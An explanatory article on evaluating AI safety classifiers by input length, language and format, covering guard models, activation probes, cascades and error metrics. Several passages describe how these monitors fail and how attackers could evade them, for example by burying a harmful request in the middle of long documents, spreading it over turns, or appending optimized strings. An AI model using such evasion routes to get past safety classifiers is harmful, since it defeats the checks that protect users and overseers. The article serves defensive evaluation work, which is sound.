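# Reporting AI safety classifier performance by input length, language, subject and modality

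## What is a safety classifier, and what does it mean to break its results down?

A safety classifier is an automated system that labels a prompt, a response or a conversation as harmful or harmless. Companies that offer AI models to the public run classifiers alongside them as a check that does not depend on the model's training to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a post about safeguards for a model with strong hacking abilities, describes three layers: the model's refusals, classifiers around the model, and offline detection. Each developer writes its own policy on what counts as harmful. Some classifiers cover a single danger, such as help with biological weapons, and others cover many, from fraud to self-harm.

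When a classifier flags something, the system may refuse, cut the answer off partway, or hand the request to a weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), requests to Claude Fable 5 that trigger its biology classifier go to the less capable Opus 5, which is called a fallback. Classifiers both flag harmless inputs (false positives) and miss harmful ones (false negatives). Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports a false positive from June 2026, in which the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade. This overblocking was partly deliberate. Anthropic launched the model with a classifier that blocked almost all biology queries because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic. An update in August cut biology fallbacks by about 85%.

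Developers usually report a classifier's performance as one or two averages over a test set. Such an average pools one-line questions with long documents, English with Hindi, and prose with code. Breaking the results down means computing the same figures separately for each kind of input. The method depends on what text the classifier receives and how it turns that text into a verdict.

### Where a classifier sits

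The simplest place to put a safety classifier is in front of the model. *HaloGuard*, an open guard model described in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), evaluates only the user's request, before it reaches the model. This stops a bad request before the model generates any text. But the classifier can't take the model's answer into account, and the model may well refuse an alarming request by itself.

*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) measured how well classifiers find unsafe interactions, meaning the prompt and the response together, when they see only the prompt. Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, had no extra training for the task. It flagged 73% of the unsafe interactions, but only about 5% of what it flagged was unsafe. Even after fine-tuning on the study's own data, which helped a good deal, more than half of the interactions that classifiers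 blocked from the prompt alone were safe.

A classifier can instead examine the response, either when it is complete or token by token as the model generates it (a token is a word or a piece of one). *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic, distinguishes the two. Checking token by token lets the system stop an answer partway through. Anthropic used to run one classifier on inputs and another on outputs. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced both with a single "exchange classifier", which assesses the prompt alone and then checks the response in batches of tokens, each time together with the prompt, because some answers look harmless without the question. In tests where people tried to break the safeguards, the rate of serious successes fell from about 0.019 to 0.009 per thousand queries, and the classifiers cost about 50% more to run.

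Other monitoring happens after the conversation is over. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues) describes a system at Anthropic that summarizes interactions and then summarizes the summaries, to find harms that show only in aggregate. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) surveys defenses against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards. It sorts the defenses by stage and by the unit they judge: a token, a whole prompt or response, or a session. The unit matters for any breakdown by length because a classifier that judges sessions receives far longer inputs than one that judges single prompts, even if both serve the same users.

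### How the main kinds work

A guard model is a language model that developers have fine-tuned on many labeled examples to output a verdict. *ExpGuard* (2026) prints the template for one, which contains a list of unsafe categories, the conversation, and instructions to check the user's message against a safety policy and classify it as either "safe" or "unsafe". Other guard models have more possible outputs. HaloGuard generates a label that combines the verdict with a policy category, and *HaloGuard 1.0* reduces this label to two values for benchmarks. The safeguard models in *SalamahBench* can also return "controversial", so whoever scores them has to decide whether to count that verdict as safe or unsafe.

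A prompted language model does the same job without fine-tuning. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind appended each input to a fixed detection prompt and parsed the yes-or-no reply of an ordinary Gemini model. They tried eight other prompts and saw no significant improvement. To get a graded score instead, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, gave a model two possible continuations, one for each verdict, and converted the likelihoods of the two into a probability.

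These kinds overlap in practice. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* groups "prompted or specially fine-tuned Claude models" together. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reasons directly from a written policy, so its users don't have to train a new classifier whenever the policy changes. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labeled examples can still do better.

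Activation probes work quite differently. As a language model processes text, it computes a long vector of numbers, its activations, for every token at every layer. A probe is a small classifier that takes those vectors as its input. In the plainest version, developers learn one vector of weights w and a constant b, multiply w with the activation vector x of each of the n tokens, and average:

score = σ( (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n + b )

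The function σ maps the result into the range from 0 to 1. More elaborate probes replace the average with a weighted average or a maximum, and this choice matters a lot for long inputs.

Probes are attractive because they use activations the model has already computed, so they add almost no computation. McKenzie and colleagues report that probes use six orders of magnitude less computation than medium-sized language models of similar quality. Kramár and colleagues report a reduction by a factor of more than 10,000 compared with Gemini classifiers.

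Developers therefore tend to combine these kinds of classifier in a cascade. In the DeepMind design, a probe passes inputs that score below a lower cutoff, flags those that score above an upper cutoff, and sends the rest to a prompted language model. Kramár and colleagues found that this cascade had a lower miss rate than the language model alone, while calling the language model less than 10% of the time. The production system in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* also uses a probe to screen all traffic and escalate what looks suspicious. It refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month on Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas the first generation had added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. A cascade's error rates cannot be determined from a test of the probe or the language model alone.

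### What the numbers mean

Suppose, to take invented numbers, that a classifier screens 10,000 prompts, of which 100 are harmful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 179 | 9,821 | 10,000 |

Prevalence is the share of inputs that are harmful, here 1%. Recall is the share of harmful inputs that the classifier flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The miss rate is the remaining 20%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the classifier flags, here 99 of 9,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are harmful, here 80 of 179, or 45%. The classifier flags only 1% of harmless inputs, but more than half of the inputs it flags are harmless because harmless inputs are so much more common than harmful ones.

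Many papers report F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) into one number, 2PR / (P + R). In this example, F1 is 0.57. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is 98.8%, but it is close to useless here because a classifier that never flagged anything would score 99%.

Recall and the false positive rate each use a single row of the table, so the mix of harmful and harmless inputs does not affect them. Precision and F1 use both rows, so they depend on prevalence. If half of the 10,000 prompts were harmful and recall and the false positive rate stayed the same, precision would rise to 99% and F1 to 0.88. Comparing precision or F1 across test sets can therefore be misleading. OpenAI gives the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model an F1 of 82.9% on one moderation dataset and 79.3% on another, ToxicChat. A gap of that size could come entirely from a different share of harmful examples,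 even if the model had the same recall and false positive rate on both datasets.

Most classifiers produce a score, and the developer picks the threshold above which an input counts as flagged. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated their exchange classifier so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Kramár and colleagues minimized a weighted sum of false positive and false negative errors on a validation set, with the heaviest weight on false positives among ordinary, unrelated requests. Both procedures set a single threshold for all inputs, which may not suit every kind of input equally well.

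AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require choosing a threshold. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one (ties aside), so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Prevalence does not affect AUROC, but the measure includes performance at thresholds that no one would use on live traffic. McKenzie and colleagues tested how well probes and language models spotted high-stakes conversations, such as requests for medical advice. The probes matched language models of 8 to 12 billion parameters on AUROC, but at a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases and the best language model 55%. The team concluded that neither could be used alone where a false positive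 directly affects a user.

### Input regimes and other ways to divide the results

An input regime is a class of inputs that share a property. The properties that matter most here are length, language, subject, format (prose or code) and modality (text, image or audio). Disaggregated reporting means publishing a metric separately for each regime, alongside or instead of the overall figure. For example, Kramár and colleagues list nine error rates for their probes, including separate false positive rates for short, multi-turn and long inputs and separate miss rates for short, multi-turn and long attacks. Training on long inputs took a lot of computing resources, so they left those inputs out of the training data and needed to know how the probes performed on them.

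A breakdown by harm category, unlike one by regime, shows which dangers the classifier detects. Strictly speaking, only harmful inputs have a harm category, so this breakdown gives recall but little information about false positives unless the testers also sort harmless near-misses into categories. Every input has a length and a language, so a breakdown by regime can give both recall and the false positive rate. The two breakdowns overlap on subject. For example, a request for help weaponizing a pathogen belongs to both the subject of biology and the harm category of biological weapons, while a homework question about proteins belongs only to biology.

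Reports can also break results down by the people affected, whether they write the text or appear in it. This overlaps with breakdowns by properties of the input, mostly for language. *SalamahBench* divides its Arabic results by dialect as well as by harm category. Dialect is a property of the text, but it can also indicate where the writer comes from, so a performance gap between dialects is both a technical shortfall and a question of fairness.

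### Where the practice comes from

Face recognition researchers were already reporting results by pose, lighting, race, gender and age in the early 2000s. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) made the practice famous. It tested three commercial systems that guess gender from a photograph, using pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from six countries. The systems were right 87.9% to 93.7% of the time overall, but their error rates were 20.8% to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

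Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed that every released model come with a one- or two-page document that breaks its results down by groups of people, by the instruments that captured the input, and by environment. One of their two worked examples was a system for scoring toxic comments, a forerunner of today's safety classifiers. Its first version did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian". They also suggested warnings about which inputs a model is unsuited to, such as "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens".

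Both works assume that someone knows which groups to look at. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) shows what can happen when no one does. A model that detected collapsed lungs on X-rays had an AUROC of 0.87 overall, but 0.94 on images with a chest drain and 0.77 on images without one. A drain is the treatment for a collapsed lung, so the model did worse on untreated patients, who were in the most danger. The dataset had no label for drains, and the gap was found only because a radiologist checked the errors by eye. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) makes the same criticism of current practice in medical imaging, which mostly breaks results down by attributes that happen to be on record. For a safety classifier, the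 length of a text is easy to record, but an attribute such as sarcasm is not.

*Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) defines a disaggregated evaluation in terms of groups of people, and separates social constructs such as race from observable properties such as hairstyle. Input regimes are closer to observable properties, so evaluators avoid the ethical problems of assigning people to groups. They still have to draw arbitrary boundaries, however. Barocas and colleagues ask how short hair must be to count as "short", and evaluators face the same problem in deciding which prompts count as "long". Barocas and colleagues also argue that most well-known disaggregated evaluations are exploratory, meaning they are good for finding possible gaps but can't prove what causes them.

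## How can a good average hide a classifier that fails?

Suppose that 95% of the harmful examples in a test set are short prompts and 5% are long documents. If a classifier catches 96% of the short prompts and 10% of the long documents, its overall recall is 0.95 × 96% + 0.05 × 10% = 91.7%. This average reflects the classifier's decent performance on short prompts and hides that it gives almost no protection to anyone who relies on it to screen long documents.

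### The overall figure is a weighted sum

Every pooled error rate has the same form as this example:

E = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₖeₖ

Here e₁ is the error rate in the first regime, w₁ is that regime's weight, and the weights add up to 1. A regime's weight is its share of the harmful examples for the miss rate and its share of the harmless examples for the false positive rate. The two shares can be very different. The test data in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026) has four parts, and only one contains harmless prompts. The other three have zero weight in the false positive rate, however many examples they contain.

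A good average is decent evidence about a classifier's performance in common regimes, but it is nearly worthless as evidence about rare ones. Error rates can't be negative, so the error rate in any one regime is at most E divided by that regime's weight. With the overall miss rate of 8.3% in the example above, the miss rate in a regime with half the weight can be at most 16.6%, but the classifier could miss everything in a regime with less than 8.3% of the weight.

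Testers also choose the weights, often by accident. If they pool their examples, each regime's weight depends on how many examples they happened to collect. With equal weights for short prompts and long documents, the same classifier has a recall of 53%. Testers could also weight regimes by their share of real traffic or by how much damage an error would do. The distillation paper averages the F1 scores of its seven harm categories with equal weights, because weighting by volume would hide poor results in the rare categories.

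Medical researchers call this problem hidden stratification. According to *Recommendations on test datasets for evaluating AI solutions in pathology* (2022), differences between subsets can exceed 20% and occur particularly in rare subgroups. Reweighting helps only with regimes that someone has labeled. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suggest that experts list the important subclasses in advance and label the test data accordingly, but they note that this misses any subclass the experts forget.

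### One total for nine test sets

The Gemini probe study by Kramár and colleagues illustrates the problem and reports enough numbers for readers to redo the calculation. The probes are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The team trained most of the probes on 3,175 examples, all short except for 41 multi-turn attacks, and tested them on nine sets of inputs.

Four of the sets are harmless. One consists of short, ordinary coding prompts. Another puts such prompts next to whole code repositories, for an average length of more than 900,000 tokens. The other two resemble attacks. One has short questions about security, such as how the 2017 Equifax breach worked, and the other has multi-turn conversations about security that never become malicious. The five attack sets contain short requests, requests placed before, after or between long stretches of code, requests that emerge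 over several turns, known jailbreaks, and requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as part of a story.

The team's "test error" on these sets is the same kind of weighted sum that it had used to choose each probe's threshold. The table compares two of the probes. The plain attention probe takes a weighted average over all the tokens in the input, so a short harmful passage in a long document can have little effect on the result. The 20-head rolling attention probe with "MultiMax" aggregation has 20 learned scorers and keeps only the highest value from each.

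| Test set | Weight | Plain attention probe | 20-head probe with MultiMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Harmless inputs flagged* | | | |
| Short ordinary prompts | 50 | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Long ordinary prompts | 50 | 0.0% | 6.53% |
| Short security questions | 2 | 10.07% | 9.40% |
| Multi-turn security conversations | 2 | 3.28% | 24.59% |
| *Attacks missed* | | | |
| Short attacks | 2 | 9.98% | 8.35% |
| Long attacks | 2 | 87.88% | 0.0% |
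| Multi-turn attacks | 2 | 35.91% | 15.44% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2 | 2.40% | 2.79% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 2 | 43.39% | 22.74% |
| **Published test error** | | **3.53%** | **4.50%** |

The plain attention probe scores better overall, yet it misses seven out of eight long attacks. The 20-head probe misses none of them and does better on four of the five attack sets. However, it flags about one in fifteen ordinary long prompts, which would be a serious nuisance to programmers.

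The weights add up to 114, so the total for the plain attention probe is:

(50 × (0.3 + 0.0) + 2 × (10.07 + 3.28 + 9.98 + 87.88 + 35.91 + 2.40 + 43.39)) / 114 = 3.52%

This differs from the published 3.53% only because of rounding. The misses on long attacks contribute 1.54 percentage points. For the 20-head probe, false positives on long ordinary prompts contribute 2.86 points, though the error rate on those prompts is far lower. With these weights, missing every long attack would add only 1.75 points to a probe's total.

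All sixteen published totals fit a weight of 2 for misses, so false positives on ordinary traffic count 25 times as much as misses. The formula printed in the paper instead gives misses a weight of 5, which matches the paper's description of these false positives as counting ten times as much. With that weight, the plain attention probe's total would be 7.3%, which differs from the published total.

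According to an appendix, an earlier version of the study used a weight of 1 instead of 5, but this doesn't explain the mismatch, because a weight of 1 would give 2.0%. The totals in that appendix fit a weight of 0.4. Misses therefore have two-fifths of the stated weight in both places, and the weight did increase fivefold, as the team describes. It's unclear why the printed numbers are off. Readers can detect the discrepancy only because Kramár and colleagues published the nine separate error rates.

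The choice of weights matters a lot for how the classifiers compare. The following table keeps the published error rates and changes only the weights:

| Classifier | Weights that fit the published totals | Weights in the printed formula | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 2.04% | 3.1% | 10.3% |
| Attention probe also trained on long inputs | 2.38% | 3.9% | 10.3% |
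| Plain attention probe | 3.53% | 7.3% | 21.5% |
| 20-head probe with MultiMax | 4.50% | 5.1% | 10.0% |

The 20-head probe overtakes the plain attention probe when the printed weights are used. With equal weights, it has less than half the plain attention probe's error and slightly outperforms Gemini 2.5 Flash.

This comparison is slightly unfair to the probes, since the team would have chosen different thresholds for different weights. The appendix reports results where the thresholds change along with the weights. Under the earlier weighting, which penalized misses less, the plain attention probe's total was 0.94%, level with Gemini 2.5 Pro and better than Gemini 2.5 Flash's 1.32%, although the probe missed 92.21% of long attacks. A simpler probe that averaged over all tokens missed every long attack and still had a total of only 1.63%.

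Giving ordinary traffic a heavy weight is defensible because attacks are rare, so a classifier that often flags ordinary prompts would mostly get in the way of people who have done nothing wrong. A single total is also convenient for choosing a threshold or comparing dozens of designs. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments did fairly well on long inputs, missing 3.03% of attacks and flagging 1.23% of ordinary prompts. But its total of 2.64% isn't much better than the plain attention probe's 3.53%, and a reader couldn't tell from those totals that the selected probe works on long attacks and the plain one doesn't.

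### Precision depends on how common harm is

Because precision depends on prevalence, it can differ wildly between two regimes that have the same recall and false positive rate. If π is prevalence, R is recall and F is the false positive rate, then:

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

A classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate has 48% precision when one input in 100 is harmful. When only one in 10,000 is harmful, its precision falls to 0.9%, so more than 99 of every 100 flags are false alarms.

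*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made this point about software that detects network break-ins. Axelsson imagined a small network that logs a million records a day, 20 of which come from intruders. A detector that catches all 20 and has a false positive rate of one in 100,000 has a precision of 66%. Cutting recall to 70% lowers precision only to 58%, but raising the false positive rate to one in 1,000 lowers it to about 2%, even with perfect recall. Axelsson concluded that the false positive rate is the limiting factor, and he expected security staff to learn to ignore an imprecise detector's alarms.

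Test sets often contain about as many harmful examples as harmless ones, which makes almost any classifier look precise. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) measured this effect for a detector outside AI safety. The detector's precision averaged 95.5% on two pools of data in which 100% and 82% of the items were true cases, but it was 18.3% on a third pool in which 10.5% were true cases. The formula above predicted 17.7% for the third pool, using that pool's prevalence and the detector's recall on it.

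Precision depends on how common harmful text is, so it can mislead readers in two ways. Suppose that one short prompt in 100 is harmful but only one long document in 10,000, and that the classifier has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate on both. A report that gave only the precision for each length would make the classifier seem to fail on long documents, although it separates harmful from harmless text equally well there. Pooling the two lengths hides the difference in precision. If a company screens a million of each, the pooled precision is 31%, but the precision is about 48% on short prompts and 0.9% on long documents, where almost every flag would be a false alarm.

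*SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service, reports recall and the false positive rate, then calculates precision for assumed prevalences of 1%, 5% and 10%. When a test produces no false positives, the formula gives a precision of 100% at any prevalence, which a small test set can't justify. *SITO* therefore uses pessimistic estimates of both rates, taking the lower confidence limit for recall and the upper confidence limit for the false positive rate.

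F1 also depends on prevalence. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) points out that a classifier that calls everything unsafe gets an F1 of 2π / (1 + π), where π is the share of items that are unsafe. On R-Judge, a benchmark for judging whether the actions of AI agents are safe, 52.7% of the items are unsafe, so this useless strategy scores 0.690. Five real models scored between 0.30 and 0.57. The same strategy would score 0.95 on a test set that is 90% unsafe and 0.18 on one that is 10% unsafe.

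### One threshold gives many false positive rates

When developers set a single threshold so that the classifier flags 1% or 5% of a sample of harmless text, that percentage holds only for similar text. Other kinds of harmless text may get generally higher scores.

In another invented example, the scores of harmless short prompts follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If harmless long documents have the same spread but a mean of 1, the same threshold flags about 9% of them. Scores can also shift for harmful inputs. If harmful short prompts have a mean of 4 and harmful long documents a mean of 3, both with the same spread as before, recall is 95% for the prompts and 75% for the documents.

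When all the scores in a regime move up or down together, the classifier still ranks harmful text above harmless text as well as before, and a separate threshold for that regime solves the problem. But when the harmful and harmless scores move closer together, as in this example, no threshold can restore the original performance.

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, measured how badly thresholds transfer for detectors that look for jailbreaks in a model's internal signals. They set thresholds to flag 5% of the prompts in Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and then applied them to harmless prompts from real users. One detector, MTK, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the ToxicChat prompts, depending on which of four language models it monitored. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model flagged more than 5%. The team used only 200 Dolly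 prompts, so some of the deviation is due to chance, but chance alone would rarely push the rate above about 9%. A threshold set on an equally small sample of ToxicChat did better, because the curated prompts had lower scores than those from real users.

The mismatch is smaller between similar sources. Thresholds set on either ToxicChat or WildChat carried over to the other more reliably than thresholds set on Dolly, although neither transfer was exact. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) built a detector that checks text against regulations in areas such as data protection and finance. Its scores still partly separated violations from acceptable text in datasets the team had left out of calibration (average AUROC 0.73), but the threshold did not carry over. With one fixed threshold across domains, the false positive rate at 95% recall rose to between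 77% and 94%, so the team sets a new threshold for each domain.

Fixing the false positives can reveal gaps in recall that the loose threshold had hidden. When Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold on real users' prompts instead, its average recall over twelve types of jailbreak fell from 96.5% to 57.0% on the model Llama-2, and from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama-3. The Llama-3 average is itself misleading, because MTK caught more than 90% of some types of jailbreak but only 0.2% of a type called SAA, which adds a specially optimized string of characters to the request.

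This was hard to see from AUROC, which was 0.918 for SAA on Llama-3. Most SAA prompts scored above most harmless prompts, but almost none scored above the threshold. On Llama-2, the scores of SAA prompts were so tightly bunched that recall rose from 11.4% to 100% when the false positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. A small change in the threshold can therefore determine whether a classifier detects all the prompts in a regime or hardly any of them.

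An average can also stay almost the same while recall on individual types of prompt changes a lot. MTK compares each prompt with stored examples of harmful and harmless text. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced some of the stored harmful examples with ones that resembled SAA. On the model Vicuna, recall on SAA rose from 1.1% to 100%, but average recall on the other eleven types fell from 56.3% to 49.2%. The average over all twelve types rose only from about 52% to 53%. On Mistral, the same change lowered recall on SAA and cut the average for the other types from 47.2% to 9.5%.

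### Attackers choose the regime

So far the weights have described how often each regime appears in a test set or in ordinary traffic. People who want to get past a classifier don't pick their inputs at random from ordinary traffic. They can translate a request, put it in a long document, or spread it over several turns. If they know which regime is weakest, the miss rate that matters is the largest of the regimes' miss rates:

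miss rate against an informed attacker = max(m₁, m₂, …, mₖ)

In the example that opened this section, the average miss rate is 8.3%, but someone who pastes harmful requests into long documents gets past the classifier 90% of the time. An attacker could get past the plain attention probe for Gemini almost as often by adding a few code repositories to the prompt. These attacks work no matter how few ordinary users send long prompts.

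Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt independently had an 8.3% chance of getting through, ten attempts would succeed at least once 58% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since a request that fails once will often fail again in a similar form, and a company may ban an account after several flags. But attackers don't need a clever strategy. When Kramár and colleagues let a language model attack their system for ten turns and told it which attempts had failed, it did no better than a model that made its first attempt over and over.

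The maximum overstates the danger in some cases. Attackers don't start out knowing where a classifier is weak, and finding out takes time and may get them banned. Moving a request into another regime can also make the answer less useful. For example, the model might answer worse in a rare language, or lose track of a request buried in code. And a worst-case figure from a handful of test examples may be due to chance (a later section covers sampling error). On the other hand, attackers can copy each other. Tehabsim and colleagues used only public jailbreaks and didn't adapt them to the detectors, yet some types got past them almost every time.

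One way to account for all of this is to measure how much effort an attack requires. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes how a developer could argue that its safeguards keep the risk of large-scale harm below some level. Experts first write a representative set of harmful requests. Members of a red team, acting as attackers, then try to get the AI system to fulfill them. For each member, the developer plots the number of fulfilled requests against the time spent, adjusts the curve for measures such as account bans, and extrapolates.

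This method makes no reference to regimes, but they affect its result. Red-teamers who discover that long documents work will keep using them, and the curve will rise steeply. If none of them tries long documents, the curve will look reassuring for the same reason that a pooled average does. A red team can use results by regime to decide where to start.

The average over ordinary traffic is still the right measure for some purposes, such as estimating the share of harmful messages a classifier catches when senders aren't trying to evade it. People who mention suicidal thoughts to a chatbot, for example, usually write in their own language and at ordinary length. The average is also the right measure for the total number of false alarms, but it doesn't show who gets them. A false positive rate of 1% overall could mean that the classifier occasionally interrupts everyone, or that it blocks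 most of what a small group of users sends.

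## Do classifiers work as well on very long and very short inputs?

Safety classifiers do much worse on very long inputs, mainly because they miss harmful passages that make up a small share of the text. This loss of detection is called dilution. There is much less evidence on very short inputs, and most of it comes from related kinds of classifier.

### Harmful passages in long documents

The most thorough test of guard models on long text is *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026). The team took labeled harmful and harmless samples from 17 existing safety benchmarks and padded each sample with harmless filler to a total length of between 256 and 32,768 words. The filler came from English Wikipedia, excluding every passage that any of several guard models had flagged. The sample appeared at the start, at the end or at one of three points in between. The team ran the resulting 30,400 inputs through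 13 guard models. Two of these can also label an input "controversial", so the team scored each of them both strictly and loosely, for 15 configurations in total.

Average recall fell by 50 percentage points from the shortest inputs to the longest, while the average false positive rate barely changed. The table shows seven of the configurations.

| Guard model | Recall, 256 words | Recall, 4,096 words | Recall, 32,768 words | Harmless flagged, 256 words | Harmless flagged, 32,768 words |
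|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard | 91.9% | 87.0% | 50.3% | 32.8% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (strict) | 87.9% | 80.0% | 33.5% | 15.3% | 4.8% |
| WildGuard | 86.4% | 13.7% | 0.1% | 16.3% | 43.1% |
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard | 83.7% | 81.3% | 68.9% | 18.9% | 20.1% |
| LlamaGuard3 | 66.1% | 25.9% | 14.5% | 7.9% | 1.8% |
| NemotronGuardV2 | 64.4% | 17.1% | 25.1% | 7.9% | 15.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 41.5% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 4.3% | 0.0% |
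| **Mean of all 15** | **73.1%** | **43.8%** | **23.0%** | **13.3%** | **12.0%** |

Results on short text are a poor guide to which model to use on long text. At 256 words, WildGuard catches slightly more than GPT-OSS-SafeGuard (86.36% against 83.73%). At 32,768 words, WildGuard catches only 0.09%, while GPT-OSS-SafeGuard catches 68.91%, the best result at that length. A company that chose WildGuard over GPT-OSS-SafeGuard because of its score on a short benchmark would have almost no protection on long documents.

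Chen and colleagues describe the fall in recall as monotonic, which is true of the average but not of every model. NemotronGuardV2 had higher recall at 32,768 words than at 4,096, and two others improved slightly over the last doubling of length. The average false positive rate stayed steady, but eleven configurations flagged fewer harmless inputs as length grew, and four flagged more.

Those four configurations often failed to produce a readable verdict. At 32,768 words, 39.7% of WildGuard's outputs and 36.0% of NemotronGuardV3's did not follow the expected format, and the team scored these as misses on harmful inputs and false positives on harmless ones. WildGuard's 0.09% recall is therefore partly a result of this scoring rule. A company that blocked every input without a readable verdict would get higher recall from WildGuard, but it would also block a large share of harmless documents.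 The other eleven configurations gave unreadable verdicts less than 0.3% of the time and still lost 41 to 66 points of recall, so formatting can't explain the general decline.

To test whether length itself was the problem, the team also made inputs of the same length by repeating the harmful sample instead of adding Wikipedia text. Recall fell by 18 points (from 85% to 68%), compared with 51 points when the same samples were surrounded by Wikipedia text. So dilution accounts for most of the loss, and the rest probably comes from other effects of length, such as inputs near the limit of what a model can process. This split is approximate because repeating a passage also gives the classifier many more chances to detect it.

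The type of filler made some difference but didn't change the result. With a smaller set of samples and six of the guard models, recall fell by 41 points in real chatbot conversations, 35 points in source code and 33 points in Chinese Wikipedia text. The sample's position mattered more. In prompts of 16,384 words, recall was 31 points higher when the sample was at the start or end than in the middle, which an attacker could exploit by putting harmful text in the middle. At 256 words the gap was only 7 points.

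All of these inputs are artificial, and their labels assume that one harmful passage makes the whole input harmful. That assumption makes sense if the passage is a request that the AI system might fulfill. It is more debatable for an input such as a long court record that quotes a threat, because a classifier that judges the whole document could reasonably call it harmless. The team acknowledges that long inputs from real traffic would be better evidence.

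Still, other studies have found similar effects. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) asked general-purpose language models to pick out the harmful sentences in a text. Adding harmless sentences while keeping the number of harmful ones fixed lowered both recall and precision. The added text doesn't have to be very long. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) tested five guard models on inputs that combined a user's question with retrieved documents, as in search-assisted chatbots. Adding even one harmless, irrelevant document changed a notable share of the verdicts.

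### How a guard model loses the passage

A guard model classifies an input after processing all of it. At the last token, it computes one score for the word "unsafe" and another for "safe", and the higher score determines the verdict. These scores depend on all the earlier tokens through attention, which gives each token a weight. The weights add up to 1, so each filler token takes a little weight away from the others.

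Chen and colleagues traced the failure through six guard models in three steps:

1. **Attention thins out.** Between 256 and 32,768 words, the share of attention that went to the harmful passage fell by a factor of 3 to 5.
2. **The margin shrinks.** The score for "unsafe" minus the score for "safe" fell in all six models.
3. **The verdict flips.** Once the margin drops below zero, the model answers "safe".

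Neither the attention nor the margin fell in this way when copies of the harmful passage replaced the filler. With filler, attention fell by only a factor of 3 to 5 while the inputs grew 128 times longer, so the models still singled out the harmful passage, but not strongly enough.

The three quantities also rose and fell together across models after the team adjusted for length, but correlations can't prove that one causes the next. Two interventions provide better evidence. When the team showed the models only the harmful passage, recall on inputs of 8,192 words or more rose from 48% to 70%. When it showed them only an equal amount of filler, recall fell to 24%. The filler contained nothing harmful, so some of the models' apparent successes on long inputs are probably false alarms on inputs that happened to be harmful.

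The other intervention targeted attention heads, the many separate units among which attention is divided. A few of these heads contribute most to finding the harmful passage. Multiplying their attention to the passage by eight raised recall by 6.4 points, whereas doing the same to randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. Attention therefore contributes to the failure, but this intervention recovered only a small part of the lost recall.

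Most models flag fewer harmless inputs as length increases, so a lower threshold for long inputs might recover some of the lost recall.

### Averages and maxima in probes

Dilution is easiest to see in an activation probe that averages over tokens. Suppose that m of an input's n tokens are harmful and have an average score of a, while the others have an average score of b. The score of the whole input is then:

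average score = b + (m/n) × (a − b)

Suppose, for example, that a is 4, b is −1 and the threshold is 0. The probe then flags an input only if more than a fifth of its tokens are harmful, so it catches a 100-token harmful request in a 400-token input but misses the same request in a 600-token input. In the Gemini study described earlier, Kramár and colleagues found that a probe of this kind missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of long ones.

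Using the highest token score instead of the average prevents harmless text from lowering a prompt's score, but each additional token is another chance for a false alarm. One probe that did this missed none of the long attacks but flagged 43.97% of ordinary long prompts, compared with 1.88% of short ones. If one harmless token in a million scored above the threshold, independently of the others, a prompt of 900,000 tokens would trigger the probe 59% of the time.

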